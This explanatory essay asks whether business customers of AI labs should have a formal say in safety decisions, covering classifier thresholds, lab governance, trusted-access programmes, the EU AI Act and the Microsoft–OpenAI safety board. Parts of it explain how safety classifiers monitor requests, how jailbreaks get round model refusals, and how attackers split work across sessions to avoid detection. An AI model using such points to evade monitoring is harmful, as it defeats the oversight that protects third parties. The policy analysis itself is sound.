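# Should customers have a formal voice in AI labs' safety decisions?

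## Who decides whether and how an AI model is released

A handful of companies, known in the industry as labs, train the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their customers, the far larger number of organisations that build products on these models, range from one-person software shops to banks, hospitals and government departments. A customer can design its whole business around a model, but the lab decides when to release it, who may use it, which requests it refuses and when to retire it.

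Labs make many release decisions for safety reasons, for instance to stop people from using a model to make weapons or break into computer networks. These decisions affect customers, but whether customers should have a formal voice in them is a separate question. A formal voice means a standing right, set out in a contract, charter or law, to take part in the decisions in a specified way.

### The supply chain

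A hypothetical firm sells software to hospitals. Doctors use the software to draft discharge letters and to ask questions about drugs and infections. The firm has no AI model of its own, so it rents a lab's model through a cloud host, a company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google that resells the model on its own platform. When a doctor types a question, the software passes it to the cloud host, the model produces an answer, and the answer comes back the same way.

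The firm is a deployer, a customer that uses a model in a product or in its own operations. The doctors are end users. The cloud host is also a customer, but it may own part of the lab or sell models that compete with the lab's. Amazon, for example, is Anthropic's main cloud-computing backer (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). So "customers" includes both a small hospital supplier and some of the largest companies in the world, and their interests in a safety decision may have little in common.

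Third parties are outside the chain. If someone with an unrelated account uses the same model to plan an attack on a water utility, the people who lose their water may never have heard of the lab, and they have no contract with it or anyone else in the chain.

### The decisions at issue

Five kinds of safety decision matter here, and each reaches the hospital firm differently.

- The lab decides whether to release a finished model, and when. If it waits, the firm carries on with the older one.
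- It may stage the release, or offer trusted access: vetted customers get the model, or looser safeguards, that the public does not. The firm's competitor may be on the list.
- It sets the safeguards, the measures that limit what a released model will do. A change here can break a feature that worked the day before.
- It writes the usage rules, which bind the firm whether or not any filter would catch a breach.
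- It can withdraw a model, from one customer or from all of them. Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline in June 2026, days after launch, to comply with a US export-control directive.

Most of these are easy enough to picture. Safeguard settings need more explanation, because no setting is simply the safe one.

### Why a filter cannot avoid both kinds of error

Labs train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Determined users find ways around that training, called "jailbreaks", so labs add safety classifiers, which are separate AI models that monitor requests and answers. Anthropic's page on the history of its safety policy (2026) describes the design the company was planning in October 2024. One set of classifiers would check the user's request and the model's answer in real time, updating a score as the answer appeared so that the user wouldn't have to wait for the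 whole text to be checked. A second, slower set would examine them more closely afterwards. Anthropic also planned a procedure for spotting new jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers against them.

The real-time classifier gives each exchange a score for roughly how suspicious it looks, and somebody at the lab has to choose the score at which the system intervenes. That choice is difficult because harmless and harmful requests overlap. A doctor who suspects botulism and a person who wants to cause it can type the same sentence about how the toxin acts on nerves.

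Suppose that a million requests arrive and 100 of them are harmful. With invented but not outlandish numbers, the choice might look like this:

| The system blocks a request when its score is | Misses (harmful requests let through) | Wrong blocks (harmless requests stopped) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or higher | 30 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 or higher | 10 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 or higher | 1 | 30,000 |

Moving from the first row to the last prevents 29 misses but adds 29,000 wrong blocks. Harmful requests are so rare that most blocks are wrong even in the first row, where the system stops 70 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones. A better classifier would reduce both misses and wrong blocks, but somebody would still have to choose a row, and that choice depends on how bad a miss is. The first row is fine if a miss means a rude poem, but annoying 30,000 users may be justified if a miss means real help with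 a biological weapon.

The two errors also affect different people. Wrong blocks affect the hospital firm and its doctors, who notice them at once. Misses mostly harm third parties, and the firm may never learn of one. A lab can ease the problem by using different rows for different customers, which is one reason for trusted access, but then it has to decide which customers to trust.

### Who decides inside the labs

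The large labs publish safety frameworks describing which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, and what safeguards they plan to apply. Executives make the decisions under these frameworks, and a board body oversees the executives.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest, took effect on 8 July. Under the policy, the company writes a Risk Report every three to six months, with extra analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any resulting deployment plans. They then send the report and their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going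 ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose much of the same risk.

Anthropic (2026) describes the Trust as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI, with trustees who hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Trust is designed to have five members, who can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. Since April 2026, the Trust can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Its influence over any particular release is mostly indirect, because it picks most of the directors, who could replace the chief executive. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker of finding no explicit mandate in Anthropic's share prospectus for the board to have the final say on releasing a dangerous model.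 That is consistent with the policy, which leaves ordinary release decisions to two executives.

OpenAI gives a board committee more power, at least on paper. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model under the company's Preparedness Framework and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone acting for him then decides. The Safety and Security Committee oversees them. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) gave this committee, together with the full board, authority to delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. Its members then were a computer scientist, a retired general, a former general counsel of Sony and the chief executive of the website Quora. Under an October 2025 memorandum with California's attorney general, the committee, which now belongs to the non-profit foundation that controls the business, may halt a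 release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

How freely it would use that power is hard to judge. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board, though the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not. The tax scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker that companies like OpenAI have to publish very little about how they govern themselves.

The framework behind these decisions is also changing. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a model called Astra came close to its "Critical" level for cyberattack skills. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

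Customers have no role in either lab's procedure. Anthropic's policy mentions some as "trusted users" with exemptions from the classifiers, and others as parties to major contracts, which the Responsible Scaling Officer checks against the policy. Anthropic usually asks "trusted external parties with relevant expertise" to comment on a draft Risk Report. These could include a customer, but no customer has a right to be asked. By contrast, at least 200 employees see the full report, and any employee can report a suspected breach anonymously. When Anthropic changes the policy, it has to publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so the hospital firm could get no advance notice.

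Many customers could not serve as outside reviewers either. Anthropic bars any reviewing organisation with a financial interest in the company, which rules out a cloud host that owns shares in it. It also wants to avoid teams whose revenue and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, which is true of many start-ups. The sensible aim is to get candid reviews, but the restrictions exclude some of the organisations that know the products best. OpenAI has also turned to specialists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the independent evaluators who would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

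This is a little odd by the standards of older industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that general risk-management standards treat "communication and consultation" as part of every stage of the process. The paper leaves the subject out of its own survey to keep the scope manageable, but it counts deployers among those well placed to solve the problems it lists.

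### The US government's entry in June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, labs largely decided for themselves whether and how to release a model. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave officials 60 days to set up a classified test of models' hacking abilities, with the director of the National Security Agency deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same deadline to set up a voluntary framework under which a lab could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days.

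The order's text puts the 30-day period before the lab's release to "other trusted partners", although news reports tend to say it comes before public release. Even favoured customers would therefore get the model after the government. The lab and the government would choose those partners together. Lobbying had reportedly cut the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

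The order treats customers only as recipients and does not require anyone to consult them. It directs Homeland Security officials to help operators of critical infrastructure, including rural hospitals, get cybersecurity tools and in some cases the covered models themselves. The order may not be read as authorizing compulsory licensing, and it creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court.

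On 26 June, before the framework's details were finished, OpenAI announced that it was restricting its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the administration's request. Only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration, could use it, and OpenAI did not name them. According to O'Brien, OpenAI maintained that the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold. OpenAI accepted the limit as a temporary step towards wider release "in the coming weeks" but objected to making this kind of process the long-term default. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that officials were picking winners company by company, without any law, process or oversight.

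This was a new situation for a customer. The hospital firm is linked through a chain of contracts to the people who set its safeguards, but it had no dealings with the officials who drew up the list and no published criteria to meet.

The administration finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). By September, large companies had read it but open-source developers had largely been left out, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*; a coalition from both left and right was asking for it to be published. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, starting with which models it covers.

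The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argued in August that this amounts to de facto licensing, since the government now determines the standards, early access and timing. The order's wording suggests otherwise. But OpenAI held back a model at officials' request even though it considered the model safe enough to release under its own rules, which is hard to reconcile with the ordinary meaning of "voluntary". As long as the text of the finished framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the same will be true under it.

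### Procedures for access, then and now

In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) found that the way labs decided who gets what kind of access was "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". OpenAI's framework, for example, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for trust. They also noted that labs have an incentive to widen access because it brings in more paying customers, even when it also helps malicious users.

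As a remedy, they proposed that each lab publish a "Responsible Access Policy". The lab would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, since a chat window allows less than a downloadable copy. It would also assess the risks of different groups of users and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking each group's access. The paper includes a sample grid for recording the results, with rows for governments and state safety institutes, trusted auditors and partnerships, researchers, and the public. Ordinary business customers do not have their own row, so the hospital firm would presumably fall under "public release".

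Labs have since adopted part of the idea. Anthropic now lists access controls for trusted users among its standing protections, and in 2024 it planned to admit partners using two criteria, their overall trustworthiness and the benefit of the intended use. Labs have made much less progress on the advance commitments. Anthropic's policy does not specify what a customer must show to meet those criteria, or what would make it lose the exemption later. Where the US government has a say in the choice, its criteria are secret.

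## Forms of voice, from advance notice to a veto

Neither Anthropic's procedure nor OpenAI's includes a role for customers, so anyone who wants to give them "a say" has to specify what that means. It could mean an email a week before a filter changes, or the power to stop a launch. Hardly anyone would object to the email, but the power to stop a launch is a much bigger request, and an argument for one may not support the other.

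### Exit and voice

Suppose a new biology filter starts blocking questions about antibiotics from the hospital firm's doctors. The firm can move to another lab's model or try to get the filter changed. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what customers and members do when a firm or an organisation gets worse. Exit means that customers stop buying or members leave. Voice is any attempt "to change, rather than to escape from, an objectionable state of affairs", so it includes a private complaint to a manager as well as a public campaign.

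Exit takes little effort, but the seller learns little from it because sales fall without an explanation. Customers who use voice explain the problem, but this takes work, and a small customer has little reason to expect an answer. Hirschman therefore expected voice to matter mostly in markets where a few buyers account for a large share of sales. Those buyers have a lot at stake and can act together more easily, and the threat of leaving makes their complaints more persuasive. But if leaving is too easy, the customers who care most about quality go first, and the seller loses the people who would have complained most forcefully. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad even though lorries were taking their freight.

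Customers can switch AI labs, since several sell comparable models. But the hospital firm would have to re-test its software on the new model, and the new lab may well block the same questions. Switching also doesn't help third parties, who aren't customers.

A formal voice is narrower than voice in Hirschman's sense. If the security chief of a large bank calls the lab to complain, Hirschman would count that as voice, and it may work very well, but the bank has no right to a reply. A formal right is attractive because a firm nobody at the lab has heard of could use it too.

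### The scale

Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969) is the best-known attempt to rank forms of participation. Arnstein had worked on the subject at the US housing department, and the article is about federal programmes that were supposed to involve poor residents in rebuilding their neighbourhoods. The ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two, manipulation and therapy, officials only pretend to involve people. Arnstein called the next three, informing, consultation and placation, tokenism, because residents may hear and be heard but cannot make anyone act on what they say. Residents get some of the power to decide only on the top three rungs: partnership, delegated power and citizen control.

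Safety decisions need a slightly different ladder. Timing matters more, because a customer has software to adapt, and so does direction, because a decision can make a model more restricted or less. Seven forms cover most of what someone might propose:

| Form | What the lab must do | What a customer who objects can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell customers what it has decided, at the time or afterwards | Adapt, or leave |
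| Advance notice | Tell them a fixed time before the decision takes effect | Prepare, or leave in good time |
| Consultation | Ask for their views while the decision is still open | Persuade the lab, if it is willing to listen |
| Consultation with a comply-or-explain duty | Follow their advice or give written reasons for not doing so | Get a reasoned answer |
| Voting seat | Count their vote in the body that decides | Win, if enough other members agree |
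| One-way veto | Get their consent before releasing a model or loosening its safeguards | Stop or delay the step, but never force one |
| Full veto | Get their consent before changing anything in either direction | Also stop a tightening of safeguards or a withdrawal |

Suppose the lab plans to lower its biology filter's blocking threshold from 0.9 to 0.7. On the invented figures used earlier, this prevents 20 misses and adds 9,000 wrong blocks per million requests. With a right to information, the hospital firm learns why its software has stopped working properly. With 30 days' notice, it can warn the doctors and arrange a fallback before anything breaks, but the filter changes as planned in both cases.

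Even advance notice can help attackers, because a lab that announces what its filter will start to catch also reveals what the filter currently misses. A lab that has just discovered a serious jailbreak shouldn't leave it open for a month to give customers notice. If a government orders a model offline, the lab may not get any advance notice to pass on. A right to notice would therefore need an exception for emergencies, which labs would be tempted to overuse.

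Consultation gives customers more than advance notice only if the lab could still change its mind. Arnstein was scathing about surveys and public hearings that officials held and then ignored. A comply-or-explain duty is meant to deal with that problem. If a customer panel recommends a value of 0.8, the lab must either adopt it or write down why it prefers 0.7. The lab can still choose 0.7 every time, but the panel can compare the written reasons with what happens next, and anyone who reads them will know if they are bad. The duty is worth much less if nobody outside the lab sees the reasons.

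How much power a voting seat gives a customer depends largely on who holds the other seats. On a committee of seven that decides by majority, a single customer's vote changes the result only when the other six split three to three. If each of the six is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest, that happens 31% of the time (20 of 64 possible combinations). If each sides with management 80% of the time, it happens about 8% of the time. Arnstein classed putting a few hand-picked residents on a board that officials could outvote as placation, which is a form of tokenism. A seat also gives the customer access to the committee's papers and a chance to argue, which may well be worth more than the vote. The closest the industry has come to a customer's seat is the joint Deployment Safety Board of Microsoft and OpenAI.

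With a one-way veto, the hospital firm could not block the planned move to 0.7, because that move tightens the filter. It could only block a move back to 0.9. OpenAI's safety committee uses the same kind of power when it halts a release. With a full veto, the firm could keep the filter at 0.9 indefinitely.

The difference is largest after a model is released. A veto preserves the status quo, so even a full veto could not make a lab launch a model that it had decided to keep back, but it could keep a released model running. A company that had built its whole business on a model could stop the lab from withdrawing it, even after the lab found that the model was helping people make weapons. It is hard to think of a good reason to give any customer that power.

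Arnstein clearly thought that higher rungs were better, which makes sense for her cases because the residents had little power and were the ones who would lose their homes if the planners got it wrong. But AI labs' customers include powerful companies such as JPMorganChase, and third parties suffer most of the harm when someone misuses a model. Giving customers more power could therefore mean less protection for the people with the most to lose, so each step up the scale needs its own justification.

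### Contracts, settings and evaluators

Large customers often bargain with labs over price, reliability and the handling of their data, but this bargaining is not in itself a formal voice. A bank that wins a concession, such as a discount, changes its own terms but not other customers', and it gains no standing in the lab's next decision. A contract can still give a customer a formal voice. A clause promising 60 days' notice before the lab retires a model would qualify, because the customer could insist on the notice even when the lab would rather not give it.

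Customers also have some control over their own deployments. The hospital firm can decline a new model, add its own filter or switch a feature off. Today it can add to the lab's restrictions but can remove them only if the lab allows it. Some people argue that deployers should instead have the final authority over how a model behaves in their own setting.

Independent evaluators see more than any ordinary customer, but their job is to find out and report how dangerous a model is, not to represent the people who use it. A good evaluator might recommend the filter that the hospital firm opposes. Confusing the two roles would be bad for both, since an evaluator who speaks for customers has a reason to play down the risks of a product they want.

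In practice these categories overlap, as the main arrangements of 2026 show.

### Trusted access

In early April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was too good at finding exploitable software flaws for general release. The scheme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers got similar tools. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the three big cloud hosts, as well as more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

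The partners clearly benefited. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, and that several were finding bugs over ten times faster than before. On 2 June the company announced that it would add about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, bringing the total to roughly 200.

Anthropic decided which organisations could join Project Glasswing. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each new organisation had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The expansion followed several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government, and Anthropic says that its conversations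 with industry and governments influenced how it expanded the programme. Partners could therefore give feedback, and some of it probably had an effect, but Anthropic described no right to be consulted and no vote. General release would wait until Anthropic judged that it had developed strong enough safeguards.

One argument against giving the partners a vote on wider access is that some of them might have a conflict of interest. The launch list includes the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which presumably gain a commercial advantage from early access to the best bug-finding tool and would be voting on whether to share it with their competitors.

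The clearest example of a request changing the programme comes from open-source maintainers, who were mostly not customers. Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. Normally Anthropic or an outside security firm checks each flaw before reporting it. Some maintainers asked for the reports without that check, and by late May Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. Others asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't write fixes fast enough. These requests raised a real safety question about how to handle dangerous information, but they didn't concern whether to release the model.

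Customers outside Glasswing can apply for looser safeguards through verification programmes. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers of access for security professionals whose legitimate work the filters would otherwise block, such as testing whether a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic's help page tells ordinary developers that they don't need the program. Applicants supply details for an identity check, describe their work and attest to the security controls their tier requires. Organisations using the API or the enterprise product can apply for any tier, but individual researchers can apply only for the one called Defense Access.

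The Life Sciences Verification Program does much the same for biology. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026), Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development because it still handed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model. The company promised trusted access to address this. The programme gives life-science professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive safeguards for biological work.

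A drug company that gets into this programme is wrongly blocked less often, so in a sense it has changed a safety decision, but only by meeting conditions it had no part in setting. If it disagrees with those conditions, it can object only as any outsider can. Applicants to the cyber programme do at least know what to submit, which is an improvement on 2024, when Kembery and Reed criticised labs for rarely telling customers how to become trusted.

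OpenAI's arrangements follow the same pattern. In February 2026 it began Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals verify their identity to use its models for work that its safeguards might otherwise restrict. The customers on the government-approved list for GPT-5.6 Sol also got only access. Such access is valuable, but it doesn't give customers any part in deciding what happens to the model next.

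### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's customers had far more influence over what the company does with their data. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. Sophisticated attackers can split a job across many sessions and accounts so that no single request looks alarming, and the company wanted to be able to link those requests. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, had relied on "zero data retention", under which the lab stores nothing, and found it difficult to use the new model at all.

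On 1 September 2026, Anthropic announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* ties the change to customers' concerns about how the company would store and review their information. The customer can keep the activity data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or stolen login credentials. The systems send any alerts to the customer's own staff, who decide what to do about them, so no Anthropic employee has to look at the data.

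Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed these safeguards with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. Security chiefs from the largest banks took part through an industry body, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk. Eight of its members worked with Anthropic on who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could see, and when a human could look at the data. A testimonial, evidently from Wells Fargo, describes the result as "exactly what we asked for".

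Launch posts are marketing, so one would expect them to feature happy customers. Still, after customers objected to the 30-day rule, which was a safeguard, the lab replaced it with something they preferred, which is more than what Arnstein calls tokenism usually achieves.

It is also roughly what Hirschman would have predicted, because the customers were few, large and well organised, and could credibly refuse to use the product. They may also have had an alternative, since the technology news site The Stack reported that OpenAI had introduced a similar data policy in August, a month earlier. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes the 100-odd customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market. The hospital firm may benefit from what the banks obtained, if it is eligible, but nobody had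 to consult it.

On the scale, this was consultation, but customers had no right to it. Anthropic introduced the 30-day rule first and consulted customers only after they objected, and it could write the next rule without asking anyone. The consultation also covered only how data is stored and reviewed. Anthropic says none of the new options changes how the model behaves, so a hospital's holding its own logs doesn't make the biology filter any more likely to allow a doctor's question that it blocked in August.

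The concession may have reduced safety. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers get zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Anthropic had justified the 30-day rule by saying that effective detection requires storing data for a meaningful period. If that is right, the company accepted weaker detection for some of its largest customers for some months to keep them. Perhaps the risk was small, since banks watch their own networks closely and have strong reasons to catch a thief using their accounts. But nobody represented the third parties who would bear that risk.

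### A customer as evaluator

On 18 September, the consulting firm Accenture, an Anthropic customer, agreed to place staff inside the lab to attack its models in search of weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), these embedded evaluators have access comparable to an employee's. They can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk directly to staff. Both companies expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work.

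Accenture also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, as Ana-Maria Stanciuc pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). So a customer now has a closer view of release decisions than any outsider had a year earlier. Accenture was chosen partly for its knowledge of how businesses use AI. Stanciuc also noted that Anthropic is paying for the work directly, although the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet.

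This arrangement does not really give customers a voice. Accenture is there to examine Anthropic, and other customers did not choose it and cannot instruct it. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and it does not mention any power for Accenture to delay a release. When Anthropic announced the deal, there were no standards for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. If Accenture tried to speak for business users in general, it would be in an uncomfortable position, because it would be judging the safety of a product it relies on while taking money from the product's maker.

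Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) asks for expertise in testing frontier models. It also bars evaluators from holding equity in the lab, as the company's rules for outside reviewers do. Accenture might meet the equity condition, but its payments from the lab and its use of the lab's tools on this scale are also ties. The non-profit METR, whose staff received similar access that month, is not a large commercial customer and looks more independent.

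Its terms are also clearer. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), METR may publish what it finds and Anthropic cannot veto the findings. Anthropic can require redactions within pre-agreed categories of sensitive information, but it also decides what falls into them. It has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. The comparison is a bit generous, because a bank examiner's regulator can order the bank to change course, whereas METR can only tell people what it saw. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

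If the published assessments are detailed enough to use, they give the hospital firm valuable information without creating a conflict of interest for it. But this is the bottom of the scale, and the firm gets the information on the same terms as any member of the public. OpenAI's embedded assessments are also evaluation, and customers have no part in those either.

### What EU law gives customers

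A legal right would give customers a stronger voice because it would not depend on a lab's goodwill, and the obvious place to look for one is the European Union's AI Act (2024). The Act has its own terms for the organisations in the hospital example. The lab is the provider of a "general-purpose AI model". The software firm is a "downstream provider", because it builds an AI system on somebody else's model. The hospital is the "deployer", an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority.

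Article 53 is the most useful to the software firm. The lab must write documentation for companies that intend to build on its model, and keep that documentation up to date. It must enable those companies to understand what the model can and cannot do and to meet their own legal duties. It must include the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical requirements for integrating the model and some information about the training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

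This is a formal right to information. A lab that changes its filter has to keep its documents current, but Article 53 contains no notice period, and the firm has no right to comment on the change.

Article 25 also requires a written agreement between suppliers and any firm whose product counts as "high-risk", a legal category that covers certain uses in areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply with the Act. A tool that recommends treatment might well fall into this category, though one that writes discharge letters probably doesn't. A well-advised firm could use the agreement to obtain a notice clause, arguing that it can't keep a medical product compliant if the underlying model changes without warning. But the Act doesn't guarantee such a clause, and a small firm would have to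 negotiate for it with a very large lab.

Article 26 mostly imposes duties on deployers. A hospital using a high-risk system must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and monitor how the system performs. If it has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. The provider here is the software firm, so the warning may reach the lab late or never. As an employer, the hospital must also tell workers and their representatives before it starts using a high-risk system at work. Its staff therefore have a right to advance notice, the second form on the scale, while the software firm has no such right against the lab.

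The duties in Article 53 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. For models already on the market when the duties took effect, labs have until August 2027 to comply. The high-risk rules, including Article 26, were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even without a delay, none of these high-risk duties would give a customer a say over release.

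Customers did have some part in writing the detailed rules. In July 2025, the Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that labs can sign to show that they comply. Independent experts drafted it over several rounds, with written comments from nearly 1,000 participants, who could include downstream companies. But the labs had a larger role. Under Article 56, the EU's AI Office may invite model providers to "participate" in drawing up a code, while downstream providers, civil society and academics "may support the process". The labs also had separate workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting.

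So downstream firms were consulted once, on general rules, with modest but useful results. Labs that sign the Code's transparency chapter must publish a contact point for downstream providers and normally answer their requests for further information within 14 days. Signatories of the safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, must send the AI Office a report on a powerful model's risks and safeguards around the time of its release, but customers may see a published summary.

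Article 89 of the Act comes closest to giving customers a say over release. It gives downstream providers the right to file a reasoned complaint with the AI Office that a lab has broken the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can demand that a lab restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A hospital software firm could therefore, in principle, start a process that ended with a model being taken off the European market. The firm would need to show a breach of the law, and the Commission would decide. The firm could not use a complaint to get an unreleased model launched or to loosen a lawful filter that blocked too many doctors.

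## The joint safety board of Microsoft and OpenAI

A software firm that complains under the AI Act depends on the Commission to take its side. Microsoft had a much stronger position at OpenAI because it helped review new models before release, through the Deployment Safety Board that the two companies ran together. Most of what outsiders know about the board concerns an occasion when Microsoft went ahead without its approval.

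Microsoft was an unusual customer. It built OpenAI's models into its own products, including the Bing search engine, and also hosted them on its cloud. OpenAI trained the models on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in the company. The safety board was separate from OpenAI's board of directors, on which Microsoft later held a non-voting observer seat for some months.

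### How a review worked

According to Futurum Group's *Microsoft’s AI Safety Policies*, Microsoft described the process in a paper released on 26 October 2023 for the UK's AI Safety Summit. In it, Microsoft (2023) dates the board's processes to 2021, before any regulation or outside commitment required such a review.

The two companies agreed on capability thresholds, and the board had to review any model that reached one before its first release or its use in a product. Part of the board's job was to find out what the model could do. For each review, staff prepared detailed documents on how the companies had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks. These covered adversarial testing, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and outside evaluations where appropriate. The teams drew on Microsoft's internal rules for responsible AI and OpenAI's experience of building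 and releasing models.

If the model was going into a Microsoft product, Microsoft carried out a second review on its own. This makes sense because a model can behave differently inside a product, where the deployer can add safeguards and measure whether they help. For Bing's chatbot, Microsoft added content filters, limited the number of replies in a session and released the product in stages. It also turned on its own content filter by default for Meta's Llama 2.

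By October 2023 the joint board had reviewed several frontier models, including GPT-4. But Microsoft's description of the board omits who sat on it, how it reached decisions and what happened when the two companies disagreed, so it is hard to tell which form of voice Microsoft had. If each company could withhold approval, Microsoft had a one-way veto over OpenAI's releases. If OpenAI's members could outvote Microsoft's, Microsoft had a voting seat. If OpenAI could ignore the result, Microsoft was only consulted.

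The arrangement also gave OpenAI a say in what Microsoft put in its products, through a review before downstream deployment, and this was the part that failed in India.

### The test in India

In 2022, Microsoft began quietly testing a new version of Bing in India. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division and resigned that April, told the New York Times he had been told that Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test (Roose, 2024). The board found out about the test through a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

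Microsoft spokesman Frank Shaw first denied this, telling the newspaper that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. The NZ Herald's copy of the article still includes only this denial. After the story appeared, Shaw reversed the denial and said Bing had run a "small flight", a trial on a limited share of users, that mixed in results from an early version of the model that became GPT-4. He confirmed that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said they received approval later.

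So Microsoft agrees that the test came before the review. Shaw's statement, as Roose quotes it, doesn't give the number of users, the date of the later approval or the evidence behind it. Shaw had also said that "a predecessor to the safety board" approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023, which is a little hard to reconcile with a joint board whose processes date from 2021. Perhaps the companies had a working procedure before they had a body with that name.

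The accounts differ more on what OpenAI did. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in a New Yorker investigation based on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, they found that OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft had proceeded without clearance. This fits an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of basing a Bing chatbot on the unreleased model, as summarised in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*.

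The Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey added more detail in 2025, in an article adapted from a book about OpenAI. In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarizes the article point by point and writes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, "allowed" Microsoft to launch the test without the safety board's approval. Both versions could be true if OpenAI's staff objected and Altman let the matter drop, but they point to different problems. In The New Yorker's version, a customer overrode its supplier, while in Mowshowitz's, the supplier's chief executive let the customer skip the board's approval.

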